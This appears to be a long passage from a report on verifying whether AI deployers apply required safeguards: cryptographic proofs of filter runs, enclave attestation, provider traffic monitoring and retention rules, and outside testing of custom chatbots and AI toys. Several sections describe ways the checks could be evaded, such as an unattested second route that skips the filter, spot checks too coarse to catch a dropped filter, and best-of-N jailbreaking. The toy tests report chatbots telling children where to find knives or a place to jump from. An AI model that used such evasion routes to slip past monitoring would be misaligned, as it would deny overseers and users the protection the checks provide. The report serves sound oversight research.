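With such a proof, a deployer could show that a classifier with a known fingerprint labelled this exact answer "safe". Anyone who had the answer could check the proof, and an answer blocked by the filter would have none. An input filter is harder to verify, because the verifier also needs evidence that the model received the same text the filter approved. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) note that existing proofs for language models cover only the model's own computation in a single inference, not the rest of the pipeline.

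Estimates of how long it takes to prove that a model produced a given output used to be discouraging. *DiFR* (2025) reports an extrapolation of about 18 days for a 2,000-token reply from a model with 13 billion parameters. The extrapolation starts from zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass of text through the model, and assumes a separate proof for every token the model writes. But a filter can judge a finished text in a single pass, so even with zkLLM the proof would have taken about 13 minutes.

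Newer systems are much faster:

| System | Model | Tokens proved per second | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 2.6 | One GPU |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million | 1.4 | Ordinary processors |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 44 | One GPU |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 | One GPU |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 111 | One GPU |

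The systems differ in hardware, text length and what they prove, so the table gives only a rough ranking. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves whole replies and reaches 1,855 tokens a minute by spreading the work over several machines. The figure for Attestable, a start-up, is the least certain. The company calls its results "alpha" and had not named its proof system by August 2026, so outsiders could not examine its security (noze, *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*).

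*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) gives the clearest account of how long proofs take and what they cost. Proving 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds and cost 6.4 cents, and proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. If time and cost shrink in proportion to model size, a proof for a filter the size of Llama Guard 3 would take about 23 seconds and cost 1.6 cents. Few chatbot users would wait that long, so the deployer would have to send the answer first and the proof later. An auditor might accept that delay and could also handle Sable's 135-megabyte proofs. However, the proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights.

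FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that Solberg compares with Sable, does hide the weights. By default, each proof covers only the one token that follows a 1,024-token text. This is a severe limit for a chatbot, but one token could be enough for a filter whose verdict is one word.

Sable and FlashProve produce proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, rather than the version companies normally run. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 picks a different next token from the original at about 14 per cent of positions, which matters to a customer who paid for the original. Filters also avoid this problem, because a deployer can adopt the whole-number version as its filter, provided it still catches enough.

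Spot checks take less computation than full proofs, but they can fail to detect that a deployer skipped its filter. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) proposes proving only a random selection of the steps behind each answer. The chance of catching false steps follows the same formula as for a random sample of deployers. Song's default settings are designed to catch cheating on at least half of the work. A filter usually takes much less than half of the computation, so a deployer could drop it and stay below that threshold. The filter would need its own proof, but the first version of Song's system does not cover outside classifiers.

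*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that checks the values along a path through the network instead of every operation. Committing to all the values takes 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM takes 388 seconds to prove the same model. But a single check could miss cheating elsewhere in the network.

### The unattested second route

A deployer could run an approved wrapper behind its website but send requests from its phone app straight to the model. Every proof from the website would be valid, even though the app had no filter. Zero-knowledge proofs have the same limitation, since they cover only the computations that the deployer chooses to prove.

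Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) address this problem on a larger scale in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They divide verifying a treaty into checking that declared uses of AI chips follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. To detect undeclared uses, they propose accounting for all the computing in known data centres and searching for hidden ones.

A model provider can do the accounting more easily, because it knows how many requests it answered for each customer. If it answered a million and the deployer can produce attestations for only 700,000, up to 300,000 did not go through the attested filter. The count requires no access to prompts or responses, so it could work under zero data retention. Some gaps would have innocent causes, such as internal tests and requests repeated after a network failure. The count would also miss requests that the deployer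 sent through a second account.

Users could help by treating a missing proof as a warning. But the chatbot that Jin and colleagues built normally gave answers without the full attestation, which users had to request. Jin and colleagues expect most casual users to rely on the community's judgement of which filters are good, so few of them would notice a missing proof.

The evidence also doesn't cover what happens after the answer leaves the enclave, so it cannot show whether a recruiter who asked for summaries of CVs went on to read the CVs. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) tries to extend attestation beyond code, with a system that attests whether an AI agent's observed actions stayed within the limits of its authorised job. This could reveal that an agent opened files it had no reason to open, but not what the recruiter did with the summaries.

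### Releasing keys only to approved software

A provider could close the second route by making the model unusable without the approved program. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a standard for this that OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, published in September 2026. The model's weights stay encrypted on the customer's machine. To get the decryption key, the program there requests a single-use challenge from a separate service, the key broker. The hardware then signs a document that contains the challenge and the program's measurement. The broker checks that the signature is valid, the document is fresh, the measurement is correct and nobody has withdrawn approval. If all four checks pass, it sends the key in a form that only that program can open.

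OPAQUE reports that it ran the exchange on real Nvidia, AMD and Intel hardware. Its public demonstration is weaker evidence because it uses made-up attestations and skips the GPU check.

Most deployers never hold the weights, because the model runs on the provider's servers. For them, the provider would restrict access to the credential sent with each request. Microsoft's Lahiri (2026), in *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments*, includes credentials among the things to release only after verifying the customer's system. If the credential existed only inside an approved wrapper, the deployer could not copy it into the phone app. The wrapper could also contain the output filter. Otherwise, evidence that this filter ran would reach the provider only after the provider had answered the request. This approach works only if the deployer cannot get an ordinary credential elsewhere,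 for example from a reseller.

Confidential computing is already on sale, but mainly to protect customers. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere sells a service in which even Cohere cannot see its customers' data, and that the company plans to publish the software so that independent auditors can check this. A provider that wanted to use the same technology to check its customers would have to persuade them to accept it as a constraint on themselves.

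Updates would be a constant burden. The enclave in Jin and colleagues' prototype contains a Linux kernel and several programming tools, and a security patch to any of them changes the measurement even if the filter stays the same. If 2,000 deployers each built a wrapper and patched it monthly, the provider would have to approve 24,000 measurements a year. A shared wrapper would need only twelve approvals a year, but a flaw in it would expose every deployer. The provider must also decide how long to accept old versions. If it withdraws approval on the day someone finds a flaw, products whose owners have not yet updated stop working, perhaps including a hospital's. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk on OpenAI's work with attested safeguards, Tetali lists software updates, incidents and appeals among the open challenges.

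The deployer's own code is another risk. It loads after the measurement, so the deployer can change its product without new approval, but a flaw in the wrapper might let that code run commands inside the enclave and bypass the filter. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only prompts from the deployer, not executable code, but this restriction would rule out many products.

Hardware can fail too. Researchers have found ways to extract secrets from enclaves or interfere with them, and Nvidia does not promise that its H100 chip will withstand sophisticated physical attacks, according to noze. Once an attacker has extracted a signing key, Pogorelec notes, nobody can tell forged signatures from real ones. This matters most when the deployer keeps the machine on its own premises, because it then has physical access to the hardware that produces the evidence, which it would not have if it rented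 an enclave from Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same check on several manufacturers' hardware so that verifiers can choose which to trust, although one broken enclave would then be enough to leak the secret data.

The requirement would also limit deployers to particular suppliers. Song objects that attestation works only with specific GPUs, and not with Google's or Amazon's own AI chips. Some deployers would have to move to another cloud to comply, and those unwilling to do so could switch to a model provider that does not require attestation. Key release therefore seems most practical for a small group of high-risk uses, where customers have strong reasons to want a particular model and the provider has the resources to review their software.

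### Human review and on-screen notices

Software in an enclave can withhold a medical recommendation until a doctor signs it, and can attest that it did so. This would prove that someone with the doctor's key approved the recommendation, but not that they reviewed it carefully.

In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) give the example of an AI system that drafts an assessment of whether an employee is fit to work at heights, and a physician who reviews it against the medical records. The employer wants proof that the records support the conclusion but should not see them. The paper treats the physician as an oracle, a source of answers that a computation can consult but not reproduce. It proves that no method can verify every computation of this kind while keeping the data hidden, even if the verifier has much more computing time. In the case it constructs,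 a verifier cannot tell a true claim from a false one without asking the oracle about the hidden data, and asking reveals the data.

A proof becomes possible if the physician signs every answer, but everyone then has to trust the physician to sign only genuine ones. Planted test cases, which put known errors into a reviewer's queue, give more direct evidence that the reviewer is paying attention (see the section on reviewers' records).

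An on-screen notice has a similar problem, because attestation covers the data that leaves the enclave, not what appears on the user's screen. A deployer can prove that its server sent the words "You are talking to an AI" even if its app hides them below the edge of the window. The user could detect a missing notice by comparing the screen with the signed response, but anyone who did that would already know they were talking to an AI, and a job applicant with a rejection letter has no signed response to compare it with.

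## What providers can learn from the traffic of deployed systems

Attestation works only if deployers agree to run special software. Examining traffic doesn't require that agreement, because every use of a hosted model sends a request to whoever runs it. Providers already search these requests for misuse. The requests also contain some evidence of whether deployers apply the required safety measures, but in 2026 the biggest customers objected to providers storing requests, and the providers largely gave way.

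### What a request contains

When someone types a message into a symptom checker that uses Claude, the checker's server sends a request to Anthropic through the application programming interface (API), which lets programs use the model. The request normally contains the whole conversation so far, any attached documents, and the system prompt, which is the deployer's standing instructions to the model. If the model can use tools, for example to search a database or send an email, the request also includes descriptions of the tools and any results they returned. The request comes from the deployer's account, and Anthropic sends back the model's answer.

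The traffic need not include the end user's identity. Anthropic lets deployers choose whether to send an identifier for each end user. It asks those who do to hash it first, so that Anthropic can tell users apart without learning who they are. It also suggests, but does not require, that deployers make people sign up for an account and store an ID with every call.

User identifiers are most useful when a few users send all the harmful requests. Suppose a writing assistant has 50,000 users, and one of them asks for 400 phishing emails. Without identifiers, Anthropic can't tell whether the 400 requests from the deployer's account came from one person or 400. With identifiers, it can ask the deployer to ban that user and then watch whether the identifier appears again. This is a rare case in which traffic gives evidence of the deployer's conduct and not just the user's. The evidence is weak,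 though, because the deployer issues the identifiers and could give the same person a new one.

Anthropic's *API and data retention* also describes "user profiles", through which a deployer gives Anthropic metadata about its customers. A software firm that sells a ranking tool could use a profile to tell Anthropic about an employer it might not otherwise know exists.

Of the required safety measures, disclosing that the user is talking to an AI is the most likely to be visible in a provider's traffic. A system prompt may tell the model to begin by saying that it is an AI, and Anthropic can see both the instruction and whether Claude followed it. But Anthropic can't see whether the app removed that sentence before showing the answer. The absence of such an instruction proves little, because Anthropic's policy lets deployers put the notice in the interface instead. A system prompt that tells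 the model to pass as human, however, would be strong evidence of a breach.

Providers can see signs of human review in their traffic mainly when the model acts through tools. Suppose a company's software for ranking applicants lets Claude call a function that emails a rejection. If the next request arrives two seconds after the call and shows that the email was sent, nobody can have reviewed the decision. If it arrives four hours later, a person may have approved the rejection, or the queue may have been slow. If Claude only returns a ranking and separate software sends the rejections, Anthropic can't see what happens between those two steps.

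### How providers search the traffic

No staff could read all of this traffic, so classifiers screen it first. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June. After each of Claude's answers, the system adds a short instruction for Claude to assess the conversation. The assessment covers whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should look at it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra compute because the conversation is still in the model's working memory.

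With Claude Fable 5, the method flags 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. These figures treat the stronger classifier's labels as correct, so a harmful conversation that it overlooks doesn't count as a miss. If 1,000 conversations in a million are harmful, the method would flag about 780 of them along with some 10,000 harmless ones, so only 7 per cent of its flags would be right. Human reviewers therefore depend heavily on the priority score. Even so, Zhang and colleagues report that the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed.

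When a classifier flags traffic, Anthropic can steer Claude's answer by adding instructions to the system prompt, stop Claude from answering, or investigate a pattern and act against the account. Steering works well against malware requests, but it does not address a clinic's failure to have a doctor check the answers.

It would be more useful for verification if a provider used its classifiers to flag conversations that produce a recommendation about a particular person's job, loan or treatment. The flags would show which accounts the review rule probably covers, though not which of them break it. Providers need such a list. OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register their applications in 2022, and auditors who visited a random sample of all deployers would spend most of their visits on firms with no duty to review anything. The list would have gaps, since one software firm's account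 may serve hundreds of employers, but an auditor could start by asking that firm who they are.

### Zero data retention and its exceptions

A classifier can do this work while a request is in progress, but it cannot review past traffic from customers with zero data retention, which Anthropic now calls "legacy" zero data retention.

Providers still keep some data under zero data retention. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and if its automated systems flag a session, it may also keep the session's inputs and outputs for up to two years. OpenAI retains images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, for manual review and reporting, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

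Zero data retention arrangements also don't cover some features. Anthropic keeps data from batch jobs for 29 days, containers for running code for up to 30 days, and uploaded files until they expire or the customer deletes them. It warns customers with legacy zero data retention not to rely on the API to block these features. A deployer can therefore wrongly believe that the provider keeps nothing when one of the deployer's programmers has switched on file uploads.

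These exceptions are poorly suited to verification because the provider keeps suspicious conversations and deletes ordinary ones. A conversation in which the model ranks job applicants looks ordinary even if nobody reviewed the ranking, so it is deleted. Flagged sessions are also a poor sample for estimating, say, how many system prompts instruct the model to disclose that it is an AI. Classifier results cover far more traffic, but they show only what the classifier was set to detect at the time, and the provider cannot check deleted conversations for anything else.

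### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention on its most capable models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires prompts and outputs for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability to be stored for 30 days on every platform that offers them. The API rejected requests for Fable 5 from any organisation that had not turned retention on.

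Anthropic's reason was that some attacks are visible only across many requests. Its example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. If each variation has a 0.5 per cent chance, the probability that at least one of 500 succeeds is 1 − 0.995^500, or about 92 per cent. A classifier that judges each request separately and keeps no record of it can miss an attack that would be apparent if all 500 were examined together. Espionage and extortion campaigns raise the same problem on a larger scale, with the work spread over sessions and accounts.

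By default, no Anthropic employee could read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could read them only through a controlled process, for instance when automated systems had flagged something as potentially harmful, and a log that the reviewers could not alter recorded each access. The rule therefore kept conversations available to Anthropic's software for a month without letting staff browse them freely. An employee who wanted to check whether a hiring tool seemed to reject people automatically would have had no flag to justify reading its ordinary traffic.

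Anthropic's data retention requirement deterred some customers. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing proprietary data would break privacy requirements, including those of the EU's data-protection law. Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. The ARC Prize Foundation also declined, because running its verified tests of the model would have exposed its private test questions.

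Anthropic had predicted in an August risk report that its rule requiring data logs would be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". It still called the rule essential for detecting sophisticated attacks. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes the report.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On 19 August, about a week after Anthropic's risk report, OpenAI instead promised to keep offering zero data retention on its frontier models and previewed Private Safety Processing, a system it was testing with early customers.

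OpenAI agreed with Anthropic's diagnosis. According to Axios, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, told reporters that someone might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Either question could come from a system administrator, but together they look more like a plan for an attack.

Private Safety Processing keeps conversations either on infrastructure that the customer controls or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. Automated systems analyze related interactions together. If they find a risk, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. OpenAI's staff do not see the content unless the customer chooses to share it in an appeal.

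OpenAI planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. It is unclear whether the paper has appeared. The August preview does not explain how OpenAI's software accesses content encrypted with somebody else's keys, or what stops it from passing on more than a label, which are the details a sceptical customer would most want to read.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

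Anthropic changed course within two weeks. On 1 September, its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that stores the conversations in the customer's own cloud account. Anthropic had worked on the system with more than 100 customers and consulted groups including the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, whose members include the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Citi, Bank of America and Wells Fargo.

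These firms objected to another company holding their data, which would have meant notifying customers and updating contracts, but they did not object to monitoring itself. Many already monitor their own staff for insider threats and wanted help doing the same for AI agents. They must also follow rules on who may see legally privileged documents, non-public information or drug-safety reports, so they wanted any human reviewer to be one of their own employees. Wells Fargo summarized the arrangement as "we keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection".

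Firms can choose customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review independently of one another. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ordinary zero data retention. For those customers, Anthropic went without the stored data it had called essential only weeks before.

The public beta opened on 23 November. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, the software creates a "Safety Case" when it finds a suspicious pattern. The customer's security team can collect the case from its cloud storage or through an API. The case contains no prompts or responses, so the team has to look up the conversations in its own storage. Neither Anthropic nor the cloud platform keeps a copy of the data once it has moved there.

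The arrangement has drawbacks for customers, who pay their cloud company for the storage and cannot submit new batch jobs to Anthropic or use its managed agents.

The table compares the three systems, assuming for the last one that the customer has chosen all three options.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the data sits | With Anthropic, or with Amazon or Google on platforms they run | With the customer or OpenAI | In the customer's cloud account |
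| Who holds the keys | Anthropic, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer, when OpenAI stores the data | The customer |
| What reads the data | Automated systems, then approved reviewers if needed | Automated systems | Automated systems |
| What the provider receives | Flags, and access to the conversations behind them | Category and severity of the alert | No flag for its staff to review |
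| What the customer receives | Notice of any enforcement | The full alert | A Safety Case |

### Who finds out what happened after an alert

OpenAI can suspend an account that produces, say, ten severe alerts for cyberattacks in a week without reading any of the underlying content, which gives the customer a reason to explain itself. Anthropic's system relies much more on the customer. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, nobody at Anthropic reads the alerts, so the customer has to assign staff to review them.

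According to *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026), the customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports to Anthropic on what it found and did. This is self-certification, in the sense used earlier, because no Anthropic reviewer has seen the transcripts. Anthropic's September announcement also sets no deadline for investigating a flag and no penalty for ignoring one.

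This may be good enough for the threats that worried the banks. A bank whose credentials have been stolen wants the thief out at least as much as Anthropic does, and its security staff know better than any outsider which employees should be running network scans at night. The arrangement looks much weaker when the customer profits from the misuse. A start-up might be slow to investigate its largest client, and a criminal group that had passed the eligibility check by posing as a legitimate firm would receive the alerts about its own campaign.

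Anthropic could get better evidence of which customers fail to act by counting repeated cases per customer, which doesn't require reading any prompts. Its software examines a rolling window of traffic, so if a customer ignores a stolen credential and the thief keeps using it, the same pattern should trigger further cases. OpenAI could build such a count from the labels it already receives.

Critics have focused on a different gap, between what the companies' employees can see and what their software can see. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* pointed out in August that, wherever the data is stored, the provider's own program has to unlock and read it to scan it. At that time neither company had published an independent audit of its design or its specific criteria for calling something unsafe, so customers were in effect choosing on the basis of press releases. Attestation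 could in principle show customers which program reads their data, but not whether its criteria are sensible.

Sanchit Vir Gogia of the analyst firm Greyhound Research, interviewed for CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), considers OpenAI's design entirely feasible and sees verification as the hard part. A system must retain some information to detect behaviour over time, so Gogia asks who holds it. Under OpenAI's design, the customer keeps the case records and OpenAI keeps the alert. Gogia thinks this shifts the burden of investigation to the customer without reducing it.

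Moving the conversations to the customer helps verification, because an outside auditor with a right of access could read them there. Under legacy zero data retention, the provider kept no record of an ordinary conversation, and the deployer might not have kept one either. A deployer that uses Enterprise Frontier Safeguards has to store its conversations at least for a while. Reports differ on how long they would be kept. The Stack reported that customers would apply their own retention policies, whereas earlier coverage expected the 30-day minimum to remain. The deployer would also control the archive, so an auditor would want a way to tell whether anything was missing.

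### When a cloud platform operates the safeguards

Anthropic doesn't run the monitoring for everyone who uses Claude. On Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company processes the data. Pogorelec reports that the cloud company also operates Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on these platforms, and that the entire data flow stays inside its environment. Even the June rule left data from these platforms with Amazon and Google.

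The product names can obscure whether Anthropic receives a deployer's traffic. Amazon's customers can also use Claude through "Claude Platform on AWS", where Anthropic processes the data itself, under the same policy it applies to direct customers. Two deployers could both truthfully state that they use Claude on Amazon's cloud, even though Anthropic's systems receive all of one's traffic and none of the other's.

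This weakens the case for monitoring across accounts. If an attacker divides a campaign between Anthropic's own API, Bedrock and Google, each operator sees only part of the activity, and that part may look harmless. To combine what they see, the companies would have to share information about their customers, which is close to what those customers were trying to prevent.

Selling a model through an intermediary such as Amazon Bedrock also changes who can check on deployers. The provider may not know which companies use its model through Bedrock, let alone what their system prompts contain, so it cannot draw an audit sample that covers all deployers or compare the number of requests with the number of attestations unless Amazon helps. How much Amazon tells Anthropic about a flagged Bedrock customer depends on their agreement. Amazon also earns money from that customer, so having an intermediary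 do the audits does not remove the conflict of interest that weakens a provider's audits.

### Why no alert reports a missing reviewer

Anthropic says its automated systems look for serious misuse, such as efforts to build cyberattack tools or biological weapons, and for signs that someone is using a customer's stolen or leaked credentials. Published descriptions of OpenAI's system give similar examples, such as users who repeatedly probe safeguards or coordinate across accounts, and agents that continue after being told to stop. An employer that lets Claude's ranking decide who gets an interview does none of these things, so it can break Anthropic's review rule ten thousand times a month without triggering an alert. A clean record from either system therefore doesn't show whether the employer has a reviewer.

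The same software could also look for missing reviewers by picking out conversations that recommend something about an individual, and tool calls that carry out a decision within seconds. In Anthropic's design, however, the alert would go to the employer. That would help an employer that didn't know about the duty because the software firm left it out of the contract, which may be common. But it would tell an employer that had dropped its reviewers to save money nothing new. That employer would lose nothing if caught, so the deterrence condition would not be met at any detection rate.

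Sending the alert to Anthropic instead would restore the deterrent, but the banks did not agree to that. They accepted software that detects thieves and rogue agents because catching them is in the banks' own interest. They would be much less willing to accept software that reports their own breaches to a supplier. The June rule had been in place for less than three months when Anthropic offered its customers a way to avoid it.

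## Tests of deployed products from outside

A provider can't see what happens to an answer after it leaves the server, but the customer sees what arrives. Shops have long hired mystery shoppers to pose as ordinary customers and report on the service. The same method works for AI products. A tester buys a toy, opens a chat or applies for a job, and records whether the required measure appears. The deployer doesn't have to cooperate or know about the test. The test covers the finished product, including any filter or notice that the deployer added after the model answered.

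Disclosure is the easiest measure to test from outside. A tester who finds no AI notice in a consumer chatbot built on Claude, either at the start of the session or in the interface, has good evidence of a violation. To test a filter, the tester has to send requests it should block. Human review is usually invisible to the tester, but an answer can arrive too quickly for anyone to have reviewed it, as when a symptom checker that should have a doctor read its answers recommends a dose three seconds after the tester describes a symptom.

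### Testing custom chatbots by the hundred

Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025) automated the method in *Towards Safer Chatbots*. They tested custom GPTs, chatbots that people build on OpenAI's models and publish in its GPT Store. The maker, who is the deployer here, writes instructions for the model and can add documents or connections to other services. OpenAI reviews each chatbot before publication. Outsiders cannot see the instructions, so they have to judge a chatbot by its answers.

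The team searched the store for words such as "girlfriend", "hacker" and "homework" and tested 782 of the chatbots they found. OpenAI's policies for the store ban romantic companionship, compromising other people's privacy and academic dishonesty, and the chatbots fell into three groups matching these bans. GPT-4o read each chatbot's title and description and wrote requests to suit it. A script then entered five direct requests through ChatGPT's website, and GPT-4o judged each answer against a detailed version of the policy. A chatbot failed if any of its answers broke the policy.

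By this standard 459 chatbots, or 58.7 per cent, failed. The failure rate was 98 per cent in the romantic group, about two thirds in the academic group and 7.4 per cent in the cybersecurity group. The team searched where violations were likely, so the overall rate does not describe the GPT Store as a whole. The standard was also strict. A chatbot that gives a forbidden answer 10 per cent of the time fails a test of five requests 41 per cent of the time, so the 459 probably include some that break the rules only occasionally, along with those designed to break them.

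GPT-4o judged answers to direct requests well, agreeing with a human annotator on 39 of 40. Three of the researchers also independently labelled a small set of exchanges, and they agreed far less on requests framed as fiction, such as one asking how a character in a story might impersonate a bank to collect passwords. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they scored 0.83 for direct requests and 0.13 for fictional ones. They left the fictional requests out of the main study. A provider that wanted to punish deployers for answers to fictional requests would first need a clearer rule.

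The most useful result for verification comes from a second experiment, in which the team sent the same requests to OpenAI's uncustomised models. The table shows the results for the 688 chatbots whose requests the team could repeat on GPT-4.

| | GPT-4 alone passed | GPT-4 alone failed |
|---|---|---|
| Custom GPT passed | 292 | 14 |
| Custom GPT failed | 34 | 348 |

Of the 306 custom GPTs that passed, 292 would have passed if their makers had done nothing, so a pass is almost no evidence that the maker added a safeguard. The 362 cases in which GPT-4 alone failed are more informative. The custom GPT passed in only 14 of them, and some of those passes may be luck, since a model's answers vary. Few makers, then, had written instructions that kept the chatbot within the policy. But GPT-4 had broken the same policy without customisation, which makes it awkward for OpenAI to blame the makers.

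The whole evaluation cost $10.06 in model fees. Rodriguez and colleagues estimate that five minutes of a human moderator's time costs about $1.25, so reviewing 782 chatbots by hand would have cost nearly $1,000. OpenAI's limit of 50 messages every three hours was a bigger obstacle than money. At that rate, one account would need almost ten days to send five requests to each of 782 chatbots.

Getting violations removed was even harder. The team emailed its evidence to OpenAI, which replied five days later and asked for a separate report on each chatbot through a public form. Two weeks after that, seven of the reported chatbots were no longer in the store.

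A later study, *Do No Harm?* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood, 2026), collected 6,233 medical chatbots from the same store, evaluated 1,500 of them, and reported that about half violated OpenAI's policies. The researchers based this figure on the chatbots' names, descriptions, suggested opening questions and policy statements, and used a clustering algorithm to set the cut-off between compliant and non-compliant. The result is therefore better evidence of how people market medical chatbots than of what the chatbots tell patients.

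The researchers also found that, of 170 medical chatbots that could send data to outside services, only 73 had a privacy policy that would open. This check is cruder than their others but more convincing, because anyone can repeat it by clicking a link.

Ogundoyin and colleagues also tested whether customers' opinions could replace this kind of testing. More than 90 per cent of the 6,233 chatbots had no ratings at all. Among the 1,000 most popular, neither the number of conversations nor the reviews correlated noticeably with how accurately the chatbot answered a clinical question. Patients seldom know enough medicine to notice a wrong answer, so they cannot replace testers.

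### AI toys and the suspension of FoloToy

The US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, has published an annual report on dangerous toys for four decades. For the latest edition, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), testers bought four toys with built-in chatbots and talked to them. Some of the toys would say where to find matches or knives. One discussed sexual topics at length and introduced ideas that the testers had not raised. The testers could tell that some toymakers had added safeguards, but these varied in quality and sometimes failed entirely.

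Kumma, a teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, ran on an OpenAI model and received the worst publicity. OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access within days, according to OPB's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025). Futurism reported that FoloToy took all its products off sale and announced a company-wide safety audit.

OpenAI told Fox Business, in *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*, that its rules apply to every developer and that "we monitor and enforce them". But the suspension came only after PIRG's report, although Kumma's conversations had been passing through OpenAI's model. One likely reason OpenAI did not act sooner is that many of these conversations would be unremarkable with an adult user. An explanation of how to light a match is alarming when it comes from a teddy bear, and the person using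 the toy is best placed to notice the problem.

Outsiders found it much harder to tell whether the suspension lasted. Landymore reports in *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that some months later FoloToy was still advertising OpenAI's GPT-5.1, while OpenAI maintained that it had revoked the company's access. FoloToy might have been advertising falsely, opened a new account under another name, or used one of the models that OpenAI lets anyone download. It would be hard to tell which by talking to the toy.

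PIRG then tested the providers by posing as a deployer. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card, and none of them asked a substantive question about the product. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated AI teddy bear on three platforms, in under 15 minutes each. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* identifies the three as Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's, so Anthropic's questions did not stop PIRG from building the toy on its platform. Google bans its models from products for minors, yet Landymore reports that PIRG found at least five toys advertised online as using them. If the advertisements are true, this is a rare case of a violation that anyone can spot from an advertisement.

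Other groups repeated the toy tests with similar results. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) covered three toys and judged 27 per cent of their outputs inappropriate for children. When a tester posing as a child asked one of them, Miko 3, for a good place to jump from, it suggested "Your roof or a window" and added a reminder to be safe, according to Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026). The 27 per cent figure depends heavily on what the testers asked. It measures how the toys respond to difficult questions, which may be a small part of what real children say to them.

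By November 2026, PIRG was testing seven toys. Two of them, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, talked explicitly about sex and suggested where in the home to look for hazardous items, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Their filters became less reliable as conversations went on. This casts doubt on quick tests of any chatbot, including the five requests in the GPT Store study, because a product may handle the first few questions well and fail later in the conversation.

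Belsky (2026) reports in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's withdrew the toys PIRG had flagged. A toymaker can soon replace a lost model provider, but one that loses three big retailers just before Christmas may lose much of its year's income. Being caught in a public test can therefore cost a toymaker far more than any penalty a provider can impose. Public tests work best on branded products that are sold in shops to easily shocked customers, and would have little effect on a software firm that sells ranking tools to employers.

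### New York's missing notices

Testers have more trouble when they cannot tell whether a duty applies. New York City's Local Law 144, which was enacted in 2021 and took effect in 2023, covers automated employment decision tools, meaning software that scores or ranks people for hiring or promotion. An employer that uses one must have it tested for bias by an independent auditor, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. An outsider can look for both the summary and the notice.

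Suppose a tester searches the websites of 100 employers and finds audit summaries on five. If only those five employers use a covered tool, every employer has complied. If fifty use one, 45 of them are breaking the law. The tester can't tell from the websites which is the case. An employer can also use AI in hiring without having to give notice, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a person's judgement, and the employer is the first to decide whether its tool does that. A firm whose recruiters read every CV and only glance at a score may reasonably conclude that it is exempt. A firm may also reach that conclusion because its recruiters say they read every CV when they don't.

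Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) investigated the law with the help of a class of students. They titled their paper *Null Compliance* because a search that finds no notice is a null result, which does not prove non-compliance.

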